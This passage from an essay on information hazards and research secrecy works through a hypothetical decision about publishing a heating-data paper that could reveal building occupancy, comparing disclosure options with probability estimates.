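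A funder in the field replied that information hazards were only one cause of the secrecy. Others included the time it takes to write things up and organisations' worries about donors and their public image. If so, much of the secrecy protects nobody from a weapon, and ending it would do little harm. For secrecy that does stem from information hazards, the critic suggested a manual on what counts as hazardous, a trusted person whom newcomers could ask, and a private forum with controlled membership.

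### Deciding about a dull paper

In a hypothetical case, a university team trying to cut heating bills finds a better way to correct hourly heating data for the weather. The team notices that the corrected data also show roughly how many people are in a building. Several cities publish hourly heating data for every address. The paper has a dull title about weather correction, and the team expects forty readers.

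That number is a poor guide to the risk, so the team asks who would search for the result. Burglars probably wouldn't, but a company that sells tracking tools to repressive governments might well look for ways to detect people from utility data. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it will within ten years.

The team next estimates the chance that the company would find the paper. The title doesn't mention people, but the text does. To test how easy the paper is to find, the team can describe the need, but not the method, to a colleague in another field and to an AI agent, and see whether they find similar papers. Suppose the chance is 80%. The company employs good engineers, so there is perhaps a 90% chance that it could use the result. It would also have a 70% chance of working out the method without the paper.

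Finally, the cities need the result for defence, because they could publish daily totals instead of hourly ones. Refuges for victims of domestic violence need it too, because their residents depend on nobody knowing where they are. None of them would search for a paper on weather correction, so the team would have to contact them. Suppose publishing daily totals would cut the company's chance of using the method from 90% to 10%.

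| What the team does | Chance that the company uses the method within ten years |
|---|---|
| Says nothing to anyone | 32% |
| Publishes everything | 42% |
| Publishes, but rewrites the paper so that a search finds it only 60% of the time | 40% |
| Publishes without its software, which cuts the chance of using the paper to 80% | 41% |
| Tells the cities, and publishes after they switch to daily totals | 5% |
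| Tells the cities, and never publishes | 4% |

Getting the cities to act lowers the risk by 37 percentage points, compared with two for making the paper harder to find. Staying silent is safer than publishing immediately, but the company would still be free to use the method if it discovered it on its own. Once the cities have acted, publishing adds about one percentage point of risk, which seems worth accepting for lower heating bills.

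The answer would change if the cities refused. Publication would then add ten percentage points to a risk that nobody was reducing, and the team might publish the weather correction without mentioning people and warn the refuges privately. The answer would change even more if the company could not discover the method by itself. Publishing everything would then raise the risk from this company from zero to 36%, and the team would have good reason to wait for the cities however long they took.
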